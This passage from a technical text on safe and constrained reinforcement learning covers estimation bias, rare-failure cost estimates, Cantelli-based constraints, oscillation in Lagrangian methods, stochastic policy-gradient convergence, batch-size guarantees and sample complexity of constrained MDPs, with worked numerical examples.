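because the minimum is never larger than the estimate for the policy that is truly cheapest. Decision analysts call this the *optimiser's curse*. It arises whenever someone uses the same noisy estimates to choose an option and to judge it. A constrained learner is subject to it in two ways. Among policies whose true cost is close to the limit, those with underestimated costs are more likely to pass the constraint, and among those that pass, maximising reward favours the ones that take the most risk.

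New data removes the bias. Another 100 trials of the winning route would show ten failures on average, whatever the first 100 showed. Trust-region methods usually don't test a candidate policy on new data before they update. Their line search uses the same batch that produced the candidate, so the test repeats the batch's errors. It is hard to say how strong the selection effect is for a neural network. The network can represent infinitely many policies, but neighbouring policies have nearly the same estimation error, so the effective number of independent alternatives is far smaller.

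A related problem arises when the learner estimates a whole model of its environment. Chow, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh (2018), in *Robust Policy Optimization with Baseline Guarantees*, study a learner that maximises ordinary reward in a simulator built from recorded data. Let e be the largest error in the simulator's transition probabilities, summed over next states, for any state and action. If rewards lie between −R and R, the policy that is optimal in the simulator falls short of the truly optimal policy by at most

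$$\frac{2\gamma R}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,e.$$

The factor 2 comes from adding two errors, each at most γRe/(1 − γ)². The simulator may overestimate the value of the policy selected with it and underestimate the value of the truly optimal policy.

This bound is loose. At γ = 0.99 and R = 1 it equals 19,800e, while no policy can fall short by more than 200, so it is informative only if e is below about 0.01. For a single action with a 10% failure rate, reaching that accuracy with 95% confidence takes roughly 14,000 trials.

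A more practical weakness, which Chow and colleagues point out, is that the simulator's optimal policy may be worse than the baseline policy. Suppose a delivery firm earns 1 on every fast trip but also loses 12 whenever one fails, so that a fast trip loses 0.2 on average. Its baseline is a safe route that earns nothing. The fast route looks profitable if 100 trial runs produce eight or fewer failures, which happens 32% of the time. A firm that then switches to the fast route loses only 0.2 per trip on average, but it would have lost nothing by ignoring the data. Chow and colleagues therefore develop methods that keep the baseline unless they can use the model to establish an improvement.

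### Rare failures

The relative error of an estimated failure rate grows as failures become rarer. Let q be the probability that an episode ends in failure, and count each episode as 1 if it fails and 0 otherwise. One such count has variance q(1 − q), so the average over N independent episodes has standard error √(q(1 − q)/N). Dividing by q gives the relative standard error:

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-q}{qN}}\;\approx\;\frac{1}{\sqrt{qN}}\quad\text{for small } q.$$

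The accuracy thus depends on qN, the expected number of failures in the batch.

| Failure probability | Error with 100 episodes | With 1,000 | With 10,000 | Episodes for a 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 30% | 9.5% | 3% | 900 |
| 0.02 | 70% | 22% | 7% | 4,900 |
| 0.001 | 316% | 100% | 32% | 99,900 |

At a failure probability of 0.001, a batch of 1,000 episodes contains no failures 37% of the time. The estimated cost is then zero, and so is the basic estimate of the cost gradient, which averages a term for each episode that depends on the actions taken in it if it failed and is zero otherwise. Without a failure, the learner therefore has no information about which actions to avoid.

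An update depends on the distance between the failure rate and the threshold, which is even harder to estimate than the failure rate itself. In *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) calculate that when a policy's failure probability is a fraction c of the permitted one, the relative error of the remaining distance is c/(1 − c) times that of the failure rate. If the threshold is 2% and the policy fails 1.8% of the time, then c = 0.9, and with 100 episodes the standard error is 6.6 times the distance to the threshold.

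### A constraint based on mean and variance

Tangri and Calliess propose a constraint that avoids counting failures. Their algorithm, Canary, is for problems where the total cost C of an episode may exceed a limit ℓ in at most a fraction ε of episodes. The direct method counts the episodes over ℓ, with the errors just described. Canary instead estimates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of C from all episodes and applies Cantelli's inequality, which holds for every distribution with a finite variance:

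$$P(C\ge\ell)\;\le\;\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+(\ell-\mu)^2}\qquad\text{if }\mu<\ell.$$

Requiring the right-hand side to be at most ε gives the constraint

$$\mu+\sigma\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}-1}\;\le\;\ell.$$

At ε = 0.02 the square root equals 7, so the mean cost must be at least seven standard deviations below the limit. If costs followed a normal distribution, 2.05 standard deviations would be enough. The inequality requires a larger safety margin because it must hold for every distribution.

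Tangri and Calliess also prove that the relative variance of the estimated failure count is proportional to 1/(qN). For *conditional value at risk*, which limits the average cost of the worst fraction ε of episodes, it is proportional to 1/(εN). For the Cantelli constraint, it is proportional to 1/(fN), where f is the fraction of episodes with any cost. If the cost is battery use and a robot uses some power in every episode, f = 1. At ε = 0.02, a batch of 1,000 episodes then gives 1,000 informative episodes for the Cantelli constraint but only about 20 for conditional value at risk.

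The advantage disappears when costs are sparse, as Tangri and Calliess acknowledge. On the two routes, for example, the only trips with any cost are the failures. Their proof also assumes that the fourth moment of the cost is not too large compared with the square of the second, which excludes some dangerous cases. Suppose the limit is 50 and an ordinary episode costs 1, but one episode in 40 costs 100. Every episode has a cost, so f = 1, and the policy breaks the limit 2.5% of the time, more than the permitted 2%. Yet 8% of batches of 100 contain no expensive episode, so their estimated standard deviation is zero and the policy appears perfectly safe.

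IcyLake, one of Tangri and Calliess's three test problems, is a 4 × 4 grid that the agent must cross to reach a goal. Each visit to an icy tile adds 1 to the cost, and the total is allowed to exceed 5.5 in at most 2% of episodes. They do not say whether the agent can slip, so it is unclear how much of the variation in cost comes from random transitions. They ran each method with 30 different random seeds, for a million steps per run.

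The table compares Canary with four other methods, using averages over the second half of training. PPO is a common algorithm without a cost limit. CPO used the number of episodes over the limit as its cost. CVaR-CPO and CPPO both limit conditional value at risk, CVaR-CPO with a trust region and CPPO with a Lagrange multiplier.

| Method | Episodes over the limit | Runs within the 2% threshold | Reward |
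|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 1.6% | 26 of 30 | 0.67 |
| CVaR-CPO | 2.0% | 16 of 30 | 0.93 |
| CPO | 4.1% | 2 of 30 | 0.96 |
| PPO | 30.8% | 0 of 30 | 1.00 |
| CPPO | 35.4% | 0 of 30 | 1.00 |

CVaR-CPO ended up right at the threshold on average, and about half of its runs exceeded it, much like the plug-in policy on the two routes. Canary was safer but lost about a third of the reward.

Canary's larger margin is a simpler explanation for its result on IcyLake than lower variance, which is probably not the main reason. When Tangri and Calliess varied ε on IcyLake with a limit of 15, Canary's failure rates settled at between a quarter and half of the threshold. They also found that the relative variance of the Cantelli constraint stayed flat as they lowered ε, while that of the other two constraints grew. But late in training, Canary's failure rate fluctuated about as much as CVaR-CPO's, with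 standard deviations of 0.0071 and 0.0075, a difference well within the uncertainty. The main comparison does not show how CPO would have done with a stricter target, because all methods aimed for the same 2%.

On the other two problems, a walking robot with a battery budget and a robot that avoids hazards, every Canary run broke the Cantelli constraint. The constraint requires a distance of 7 standard deviations to the limit, but the typical distance was 6.1 on the first problem and 5.0 on the second. Most of these runs still met the 2% threshold, all 30 on the first problem and 26 on the second, because Cantelli's inequality requires a larger margin than their actual cost distributions needed. Canary also has a CPO-style bound on how far an update can break its constraint, but like CPO's, the bound holds only if the update is solved exactly, and it leaves out estimation error.

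### Oscillation at the limit

A training run estimates costs again at every update. Suppose the learner on the two routes draws 100 new fast trips at each update and recomputes the plug-in policy. Its probability of taking the fast route fluctuates around 0.5, and just under half of its policies exceed the limit. Cost regret grows by 0.009 per update and reaches 0.9 after 100 updates. If the learner kept all its earlier trips, the estimate would improve over time, and cost regret after 100 updates would be about 0.12. Methods such as TRPO and CPO usually discard each batch after one update, because its advantage estimates apply to the policy that collected it.

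Milosevic and colleagues blame CPO's oscillation on noise in the estimated cost advantages and on a constraint that has no effect on an update until the policy is close to the limit. Until then, the policy updates as if there were no constraint, so a small error in one batch is enough to push it over the limit. In their comparison of ten methods on eight simulated robot tasks, a Lagrangian version of TRPO was safe at the end of training but had notably higher cost regret than the other methods that ended up safe.

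C-TRPO's barrier slows the policy's approach to the cost limit, but its position depends on the estimated margin. It is undefined when that margin is negative. The earlier policy with p = 0.45 is safe, with a true margin of 0.005. Yet 47% of 100-trip batches under this policy contain five or more failures, which makes the estimated margin zero or negative and the barrier infinitely steep or undefined. With 10,000 trips per batch, this happens in about 1% of batches.

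Underestimating the cost is more dangerous than overestimating it. If the batch contains only two failures, the estimated margin is 0.03, six times the true one, and the barrier has little effect on the update. The policy can then move to about p = 0.52, as with an ordinary trust region, and exceed the limit. A policy that is already over the limit, with p = 0.55 and a cost of 0.055, appears safe in 35% of batches of 100, and in those batches C-TRPO's recovery step does not start. Milosevic and colleagues report that C-TRPO's performance depended closely on how accurately it estimated the barrier divergence, and that this estimate was noisier than the estimate of the KL divergence.

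Lagrangian methods can oscillate even with perfect estimates. The standard rule raises the multiplier, the penalty on cost, in proportion to the current violation, so the multiplier keeps rising until the cost falls to the limit. It is then at its highest and pushes the cost well below the limit, before falling slowly and letting the cost rise again. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, attribute oscillation to this delay, noisy cost estimates and the shifts caused by policy updates. To reduce it, they use active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), a control technique that treats all these influences as one disturbance, estimates it from the observed costs and corrects for it.

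In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues separate two of these influences. Let B be the largest possible cost of an episode, N the number of independent trajectories per update, K the number of updates and δ the radius of the trust region. With probability at least 1 − η, every change in observed cost from one update to the next satisfies

$$\big|\hat V_c^{\pi_{k+1}}-\hat V_c^{\pi_k}\big|\;\le\;\underbrace{\frac{2B\sqrt{2\delta}}{1-\gamma}}_{\text{policy drift}}\;+\;\underbrace{2B\sqrt{\frac{\log(2K/\eta)}{2N}}}_{\text{sampling error}}.$$

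The first term bounds how much the true cost can change when the policy moves within its trust region. Zhang and colleagues state this bound as an assumption and sketch a proof. A smaller trust region shrinks only this term. The second term appears because the learner estimates both costs, and each estimate can be wrong. It follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the error of an average of independent bounded quantities. Collecting more trajectories shrinks only the second term.

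It is weak as a numerical bound. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the drift term is 28B, although no change can exceed B. Reducing the term to 0.1B would require a δ of about 0.0000001. The sampling term is more useful. For 500 updates and η = 0.05, it is 0.45B with 100 trajectories per update and 0.045B with 10,000.

The observed cost varies between batches even when the policy is fixed. On the two routes, two batches of 100 trips under the exact optimum typically differ by about 0.03 in average cost, more than half the limit. An oscillating cost curve therefore doesn't prove that the policy is oscillating. To account for this when measuring fluctuations in the failure rate, Tangri and Calliess divide the second half of training into 12 blocks, compute the variance of the failure rate between blocks, and subtract the variance that sampling alone would produce under a fixed policy.

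The same caution applies to the results of Zhang and colleagues. In one task, a simulated car pushes a box past hazards, with a cost limit of 25. TRPO with a standard multiplier exceeded the limit in 55% of measurements during training, and its average cost was 31.0. An earlier improvement to the multiplier, which also reacts to the size and trend of the current violation, exceeded the limit in 45% of measurements, with an average cost of 25.8. This is about what one would expect from policies that stay close to the limit. ADRC lowered the rate to 29%, but its average cost was only 20.5. Part of its advantage may therefore come from staying further below the limit, and not just from smoother training.

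## Do improvement guarantees survive sampled gradients?

Many reinforcement learning methods improve a policy by following the *policy gradient*, the direction in parameter space in which expected reward rises fastest. With the exact gradient, a short enough step always increases expected reward, unless the gradient is zero. A gradient estimated from sampled actions can point the wrong way, and a bad update also changes which actions the learner samples next, which can make another error more likely.

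### How a faster method can settle on the wrong action

*Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) studies this feedback in *bandits*, which are problems with a single decision between several actions. Its *softmax* policies give each action a parameter θ(a) and choose it with probability proportional to e^θ(a).

With exact gradients, the ordinary policy gradient's shortfall from the optimal reward after t updates is proportional to 1/t. The *natural policy gradient*, the prototype for TRPO, measures step size by KL divergence instead of by the change in parameters, and its shortfall shrinks exponentially. When the learner instead samples one action per update and estimates the gradient from its reward, the ordinary gradient still converges to the optimal policy, but the natural gradient has a positive probability of settling on any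 of the actions, including the worst. This analysis assumes positive, noise-free rewards, so the only randomness is in which action the learner samples.

Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, had already worked out a case with two actions. In an equivalent version, the good action earns 2 and the bad one earns 1. If p is the probability of the good action, one parameter describes the policy, the log-odds θ = log(p/(1 − p)). The exact natural gradient raises θ by the step size α at every update. The sampled version divides the observed reward by the probability of the sampled action, which makes the estimate correct on average:

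$$\Delta\theta=\begin{cases}+2\alpha/p & \text{with probability } p \text{ (good action)}\\[2pt] -\alpha/(1-p) & \text{with probability } 1-p \text{ (bad action)}\end{cases}$$

The average change is 2α − α = α, as it should be. But both rewards are positive, so every update makes whichever action was sampled more likely.

Start at p = 0.5 with α = 1. Half the time the learner samples the bad action first, and p drops to 0.12. A second bad choice, now 88% likely, takes it to 0.042, and a third takes it to 0.015. The probability that the learner never tries the good action at all is

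$$0.5\times 0.881\times 0.958\times 0.985\times\cdots\approx 0.41.$$

The product stays above zero because p shrinks so quickly that the chances of trying the good action, added up over all updates, have a finite sum. Halving the step size to 0.5 lowers the product to 0.24, but no constant step size brings it to zero. Chung and colleagues ran this problem 100 times at each of three step sizes, with 200 updates per run. Five runs ended on the bad action at the smallest step size, 14 at the middle one and 22 at the largest. According to Mei and colleagues, sampling a larger fixed number of actions per update does not remove the risk of this failure.

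The ordinary gradient avoids the trap because its updates shrink as the policy becomes more certain. In the same example, a good action raises θ by 2α(1 − p) and a bad one lowers it by only αp. After t bad choices in a row, p is roughly 1/(αt). These probabilities sum to infinity, so the learner eventually tries the good action with probability one.

Mei and colleagues measure this difference by the *committal rate*. If the learner samples the same action at every update and the total probability of all other actions falls as 1/t^κ after t updates, the committal rate is κ. The rate is 1 for the ordinary gradient and infinite for the natural gradient. To reach the optimum with probability one, a method must have a rate of at most 1 for every suboptimal action. This condition is not sufficient, because a method that never changes its policy meets it with a rate of zero but never improves.

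They also prove a trade-off for methods that commit equally fast to the best action and to at least one other, and that give the best action its highest probability when they sample it every time. Such a method can reach the optimum with probability one, or it can have a chance of converging faster than 1/t, but not both. A learner that accepts the risk of getting stuck can run the fast method several times and keep the best result. If 22% of runs get stuck, three independent runs all get stuck about 1% of the time. Identifying the best run is easy when rewards are noiseless, but takes more data otherwise.

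Mei and colleagues suggest that this trade-off explains why the results of TRPO and the related method PPO vary so much across random seeds. This explanation is plausible but unproven. Both methods normally use advantages, whereas the example above depends on raw rewards that reinforce every action.

### Baselines and smaller commitments

Using an advantage amounts to subtracting a number, called a *baseline*, from the reward. This baseline is unrelated to a baseline policy. The subtraction leaves the average gradient unchanged. With a baseline of 1.5 in the two-action example, the good action has an adjusted reward of 0.5 and the bad one −0.5. Sampling the bad action now makes it less likely, so every update moves in the right direction. Any baseline between 1 and 2 has this effect.

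Chung and colleagues show that a baseline can affect which policy the natural gradient converges to, beyond its usual role of reducing the variance of the gradient estimate. In a problem with three actions worth 1, 0.7 and 0, they prove that the natural gradient can converge to a suboptimal action when it uses the baseline that minimizes variance. A different baseline, with higher variance, leads to the optimal policy with probability one. The minimum-variance baseline can lie below 0.7, in which case sampling the second-best action makes that action more likely.

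*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) extends the remedy to any number of actions. If the baseline is the policy's true value, the sampled natural gradient converges to the optimum with probability one, and its expected shortfall is at most proportional to 1/t. The baseline leaves the variance of the estimate unbounded but lowers the committal rate from infinity to 1. As one action comes to dominate, the policy's value approaches that action's reward, so the difference between them, which drives the update, shrinks towards zero.

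When the learner observes each sampled action's exact mean reward, any constant step size works, and no update lowers the expected reward. With noisy rewards, this guarantee holds only on average, because a good action can return a bad reward and lose probability. The step size must also be proportional to the gap between the sampled action's true mean reward and the policy's true value. A learner knows neither value, and the paper leaves the use of estimated baselines as an open question.

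Convergence can also take a very long time. In one simulation from the same paper, the best of 20 actions was worth about 0.97 and the second-best about 0.95. Rewards were very noisy, and the policy started with a probability of 0.88 on the second-best action. It took about eight million updates to switch to the best one.

The ordinary gradient needs no baseline, but for a long time its analysis seemed to require shrinking steps. Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*, start from the standard bound on one update. If rewards lie between −R and R, g is the true gradient and η is the step size, the expected improvement is at least

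$$\eta\,\|g\|^2-\tfrac{5}{2}R^2\eta^2.$$

The first term is progress and the second is the loss caused by noise. The gradient goes to zero near an optimum, so with a constant step size the noise term eventually exceeds the progress term. Mei, Zhong and colleagues prove that this bound is too pessimistic. When a softmax policy puts almost all its probability on one action, it samples that action nearly every time and the resulting updates are tiny, so the noise shrinks along with the progress. They conclude that a small constant step size reaches the optimum with probability one, at a rate of 1/t. The constant in this rate depends on the problem and the starting policy.

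*Small steps no more* (2025) removes the condition that the step size be small. The ordinary gradient converges to the best action with probability one at any constant step size, as long as rewards are bounded and no two actions have the same mean reward. The proof first shows that the learner never ends up sampling only one action, which is how the natural gradient fails.

Although the method converges in the long run, *Small steps no more* acknowledges that expected reward can fall at individual updates. Take the two actions worth 2 and 1 again, with p = 0.9 and a step size of 10. Sampling the better action raises p to 0.985, while sampling the worse one cuts it to 0.001, so p falls to 0.887 on average. The method will eventually recover, but a robot or a delivery firm has to use the bad policy in the meantime.

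Theorems for problems with many states often promise something weaker than improvement at each update, too:

- Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, prove that their sampled updates approach a *stationary point*, where the gradient is zero. In a bandit, every policy that always picks the same action is stationary, including the worst one.
- Wu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Optimal Policy Optimization with Stable at Any Time Guarantee*, bound the total shortfall over all episodes with high probability. Despite the title, a single update may still make the policy worse.
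- Mondal and Aggarwal (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Constrained Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization*, use many samples to estimate each natural gradient and prove convergence on average. They assume that the Fisher matrix, which measures how strongly the parameters affect the policy, stays a fixed distance from zero. In the two-action example it equals p(1 − p), which goes to zero exactly when the policy gets stuck, so the assumption rules out the failure.

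### How many trajectories a reliable step takes

Other researchers have sought improvement at every update. *Adaptive Step-Size for Policy Gradient Methods* (Pirotta, Restelli and Bascetta, 2013) derives a lower bound on the improvement from an update and chooses the step size that maximises that bound. Papini, Pirotta and Restelli extended the idea to choosing the number of trajectories in *Adaptive Batch Size for Safe Policy Gradients* (2017), and later to broader classes of policies. In this literature, "safe" means that reward does not fall, whether or not there is a cost limit.

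The reasoning takes only a few lines. Let J(θ) be the expected reward, g its true gradient and ĝ the estimate, and suppose that the estimate is off by at most ε. Suppose also that L bounds the curvature of J, as in SB-TRPO's theorem for finite steps, although that theorem requires exact gradients. A step of αĝ then changes the reward by at least

$$\alpha\,g\cdot\hat g-\tfrac{L}{2}\alpha^2\|\hat g\|^2\;\ge\;\alpha\,\|\hat g\|\,(\|\hat g\|-\varepsilon)-\tfrac{L}{2}\alpha^2\|\hat g\|^2 .$$

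If ε is smaller than the length of ĝ, the right-hand side is largest at

$$\alpha=\frac{1}{L}\Big(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{\|\hat g\|}\Big),\qquad\text{where it equals}\qquad \frac{(\|\hat g\|-\varepsilon)^2}{2L}.$$

If ε is larger, the true gradient might point the opposite way, and no step is justified.

Chebyshev's inequality connects ε to the number of trajectories N. Let V be the variance of the gradient estimate from a single trajectory, summed over all parameters. For the average of N independent, unbiased estimates,

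$$P\big(\|\hat g-g\|\ge\varepsilon\big)\;\le\;\frac{V}{N\varepsilon^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side to δ gives ε = √(V/(δN)). The learner can therefore take a step only if N exceeds V/(δ‖ĝ‖²). The largest guaranteed improvement *per trajectory* comes from four times that number:

$$N=\frac{4V}{\delta\,\|\hat g\|^2},\qquad \alpha=\frac{1}{2L},\qquad\text{guaranteed improvement}=\frac{\|\hat g\|^2}{8L}.$$

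With V = 1 and δ = 0.05, a gradient of length 0.2 requires 2,000 trajectories, one of length 0.1 requires 8,000, and one of length 0.05 requires 32,000. Halving the length quadruples the required batch and cuts the guaranteed improvement to a quarter, so the guaranteed improvement per trajectory falls by a factor of sixteen. The gradient is zero at an optimum, so the required batch grows without bound as the policy approaches one.

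This calculation holds V fixed, which is reasonable for a robot whose policy adds a constant amount of random variation to each movement. For softmax policies, the required batch grows more slowly because of the fading noise that Mei and colleagues identified in 2023. In the two-action example with the ordinary gradient, V becomes almost equal to the length of the gradient as p approaches 1, so halving the gradient only doubles the batch. The formula still gives about 1,100 samples at p = 0.9, 8,200 at p = 0.99 and 80,000 at p = 0.999.

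The risk of failure also adds up over updates, as in the guarantee by Mestres and colleagues. Keeping the total risk at 5% over 100 updates requires δ = 0.0005 for each, and so a batch 100 times larger than a 5% risk on a single update would need. Chebyshev's inequality requires such a large increase because it assumes only a finite variance. If each trajectory's contribution is bounded, sharper inequalities depend on log(1/δ) instead of 1/δ, and the batch grows by a factor of only about 2.5. The batch size still depends on the squared length of the gradient.

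The learner must also know V and L, or upper bounds on them. V adds up the variance of every parameter, so it can be very large for a neural network. The bound on L that Liu and colleagues derive for a broad class of objectives contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)³, which is a million at γ = 0.99. Using this bound for L would make a step size of 1/(2L) tiny.

The formula for N contains ĝ, which is available only after sampling. If the learner keeps adding trajectories until the estimated gradient is long enough, it is more likely to stop when the estimate happens to be too long, which is another form of the optimiser's curse. The learner can avoid this by choosing N from a small pilot batch and then estimating the gradient from new trajectories, or by dividing δ among its checks.

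### Why policies improve with poor gradient estimates

Common deep reinforcement learning methods use far smaller batches than these. Standard implementations of TRPO and PPO used about 2,000 state–action pairs per gradient estimate when Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues studied them on simulated robots in *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (2020). The researchers froze a policy, estimated its gradient repeatedly from separate batches and computed the cosine similarity between the estimates, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. They also compared the estimates with a much more accurate gradient from a far larger sample. At the usual batch size, agreement was poor on both measures and got worse on harder tasks and later in training, although the policies kept improving.

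A hypothetical figure helps to interpret this result. If V/N is the variance of an estimate from N samples, two independent estimates have an average cosine similarity of roughly

$$\frac{\|g\|^2}{\|g\|^2+V/N}.$$

A similarity of 0.1 would mean that the variance is nine times the squared length of the true gradient. If the 2,000 samples were independent, the Chebyshev rule with δ = 0.05 would then require 720 times as many, or about 1.4 million samples per update.

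Improvement on average is much cheaper. For an unbiased estimate with variance V/N, the bound from stochastic optimisation that Chung and colleagues cite is

$$\mathbb{E}[J(\theta+\alpha\hat g)]-J(\theta)\;\ge\;\Big(\alpha-\frac{L\alpha^2}{2}\Big)\|g\|^2-\frac{L\alpha^2}{2}\cdot\frac{V}{N}.$$

The noise term contains α², so a small enough step makes the right-hand side positive for any batch size. At a similarity of 0.1, any step size below 0.2/L is small enough. The best step size, 0.1/L, guarantees a tenth of the expected improvement available with the exact gradient. Many individual updates may lower the reward, but the gains outweigh the losses. Shorter steps cannot provide the stronger guarantee for each update, because a short step in a wrong direction still lowers the reward. The observations by Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues are therefore consistent with the theory. They also illustrate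 that a rising reward curve is not evidence that individual updates are reliable.

Measurements support the prediction that the required batch grows during training. McCandlish, Kaplan and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, studied the *gradient noise scale*, essentially V/‖g‖², in tasks that included Atari games and Dota 2, and found that it rises as a model's performance improves.

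### Errors that more trajectories cannot remove

Chebyshev's inequality assumes that the estimates are right on average. If they are not, ε must also cover the systematic error. Mestres and colleagues' bound for cost limits includes such errors as separate terms. *EPRO* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies a systematic error that arises when developers train language models by reinforcement learning.

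Developers usually generate a model's responses with one program and compute its updates with another. Both use the same parameters, but differences in numerical precision and implementation give slightly different probabilities for the next token (a word or word fragment). Wang and colleagues call the policy in the first program the *execution policy* and the one in the second the *training policy*. The goal is to improve the execution policy, but developers often make several updates after each batch of responses without loading the new parameters into the first program, so they do not know what the execution policy has become.

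EPRO predicts the execution policy's current logits, the scores a language model computes for each possible token and converts into probabilities. It takes the execution policy's logits from when the responses were generated and adds the change in the training policy's logits since then. This prediction is exact at first and becomes less accurate as updates accumulate.

Wang and colleagues then prove a guarantee with the same structure as the calculation above. Let ĝ now be the gradient for the *predicted* execution policy. Suppose that the KL divergence between the actual and predicted policies is at most ε_pred with probability at least 1 − δ, and that the two programs' logits respond to a parameter change in ways that differ by at most ρ. Under some further regularity conditions, the step size

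$$\alpha=\frac1L\left(1-\frac{C_1\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{pred}}}+C_2\,\rho}{\|\hat g\|}\right)$$

does not lower the execution policy's reward, with probability at least 1 − δ. C₁ and C₂ are constants. The prediction error has simply taken the place of ε, and if it exceeds the length of ĝ, the theorem justifies no update.

This high-probability guarantee does not cover sampling error. Wang and colleagues assume an exact objective to isolate the prediction error, so δ measures only the probability of a poor prediction. A complete rule would have to add the two errors. If ĝ has length 0.1 and the prediction error contributes 0.06, the sampling error must stay below 0.04. With V = 1 and a 5% risk of sampling failure, this takes more than 12,500 independent responses, compared with 2,000 if the prediction were perfect. If the prediction error contributes more than 0.1, no number of responses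 is enough.

The algorithm that Wang and colleagues run also departs from the theorem because it cannot observe the prediction error during training. It instead uses *Policy Shift*, the standard deviation of the changes in the training policy's log-probabilities since the responses were generated. The larger the shift, the more EPRO weakens updates that would push the policy further in the same direction. To test this substitute, Wang and colleagues scaled up a recorded update by several factors and measured the actual execution policy each time. Policy Shift identified the least accurate predictions better than PPO's probability ratio did. It is therefore a useful warning signal, but it only ranks errors and does not provide the upper bound that the theorem requires.

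EPRO also had the highest average accuracy of the methods compared on seven mathematical benchmarks, for each of four Qwen3 language models. Those scores measure the trained models, so they cannot show how often an individual update made the execution policy worse.

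## How much data does keeping a cost limit take?

The plug-in policy breaks the cost limit about half the time because it leaves no margin for underestimated costs. A learner can add a margin by keeping an *upper confidence bound* on the cost, rather than the estimate itself, within the limit. The true cost exceeds this bound with probability at most δ. The margin reduces reward, but it shrinks with more data.

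### A margin for error

On the two routes, suppose the learner has seen a failure rate of q̂ in n fast trips. Hoeffding's inequality gives the upper bound

$$q_U=\hat q+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

and the learner takes the fast route with probability 0.05/q_U. With δ = 0.05 and an observed rate of 0.1, the margin after 100 trials is 0.122, so the learner may take the fast route 22% of the time. After 10,000 trials the margin is 0.012 and the share rises to 45%, against 50% in the exact solution. Getting to 49% takes about 360,000 trials.

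Hoeffding's inequality holds for any quantity between 0 and 1, which makes it loose for rare failures. Even if none of the 100 trials fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.122, which is above the true rate of 0.1, so this learner can't exceed the limit after 100 trials. With an exact binomial bound and the same 95% guarantee, the learner can take the fast route 30% of the time after 100 trials and 48% after 10,000.

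### Allowing a small violation or none

The amount of data depends heavily on whether the final policy may exceed the limit slightly. Suppose the vehicle's reward should be within 0.005 of the optimum. If its cost may also exceed the limit by 0.005, any p between 0.495 and 0.55 is acceptable. If the cost may not exceed the limit at all, p must be between 0.495 and 0.5. A learner that aims inside the acceptable range needs about 12,500 trials to land in the wider range with 95% probability, and about 1.4 million to land in the narrower one.

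Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, worked out how the two requirements differ in general. They call them *relaxed feasibility* and *strict feasibility*. Their CMDPs are *tabular*, with S states and A actions that a program can list one by one. Rewards and costs are known and lie between 0 and 1 per step, while the transition probabilities are unknown. The learner has a *generative model*, a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action it asks about. It must come within ε of the optimal reward, and under relaxed feasibility it may exceed the cost limit by up to ε. Up to constants and logarithms, the numbers of samples needed are

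$$\text{relaxed: }\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2},\qquad\qquad \text{strict: }\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2\zeta^2},$$

where ζ is the Slater margin.

Both rates are essentially the best possible. The relaxed rate matches a known lower bound for maximising reward with no cost limit, so adding a limit that the policy may slightly exceed requires almost no extra data. For strict feasibility, Vaswani and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same form as their upper bound, so no method can succeed on every such problem with substantially fewer samples.

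The strict rate is larger than the relaxed one by a factor of 1/((1 − γ)ζ)², the square of the ratio of the largest possible total cost to the Slater margin. At γ = 0.99 the largest total is 100, so with a Slater margin of 10 the strict requirement takes 100 times as much data. With 100 states, four actions and ε = 5, the formulas give 16 million samples for the relaxed requirement and 1.6 billion for the strict one. These figures show only how the sample count scales. Including the constants from the proof multiplies the relaxed figure by about 4,600 and by a logarithmic factor.

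The algorithm behind these bounds draws the same number of samples for each state and action, estimates the transition probabilities and then solves the estimated CMDP with an altered cost limit. It raises the limit by 3ε/8 for relaxed feasibility and lowers it by an amount proportional to ε(1 − γ)ζ for strict feasibility. The solver alternates between finding the best policy for reward minus λ times cost and adjusting the multiplier λ. It returns a mixture that picks one of these policies at random at the start of each episode, and only the mixture's average cost has to meet the limit.

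The solver uses the same samples to choose these policies and to estimate their costs, so the optimiser's curse is a risk here too. Vaswani and colleagues restrict λ to a finite grid and prove that the estimates are accurate for the best policy at every grid point, whichever points the solver uses. They also add small random amounts to the rewards so that one action is clearly best in each state and small estimation errors do not change the policy.

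### Why the Slater margin matters

Lowering the target by some amount Δ costs reward, and the Slater margin determines how much. One way to cut the optimal policy's cost by Δ is to follow the safest available policy in a fraction Δ/ζ of episodes, because that policy lies ζ below the limit. This gives up at most the same fraction of the total reward, which is at most 1/(1 − γ). The loss is therefore no more than

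$$\frac{\Delta}{\zeta\,(1-\gamma)}.$$

In the two-route example, lowering the target from 0.05 to 0.045 means switching a tenth of episodes to the safe route, which reduces the reward from 0.5 to 0.45.

To keep the loss below ε, the learner can use a margin of at most Δ = ε(1 − γ)ζ, so its cost estimates must be accurate to within Δ. With N samples for each state and action, their error is about 1/√(N(1 − γ)³). Setting this error equal to Δ gives N = 1/((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²), and multiplying by SA gives the strict rate.

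Relaxed feasibility raises the cost limit enough that the truly optimal policy still meets it despite estimation errors. The learner therefore gives up no reward for safety, and the sample bound does not depend on ζ.

To see the effect, suppose the safe route also fails sometimes, at a cost of 0.045, and the fast route costs 0.055. The optimal policy still takes the fast route half the time, but the Slater margin falls from 0.05 to 0.005. An error of 0.001 in the estimated cost now changes the reward by 0.1 instead of 0.01. Meeting the strict requirement takes about a hundred times as many trials as before, while the relaxed requirement is no harder to meet.

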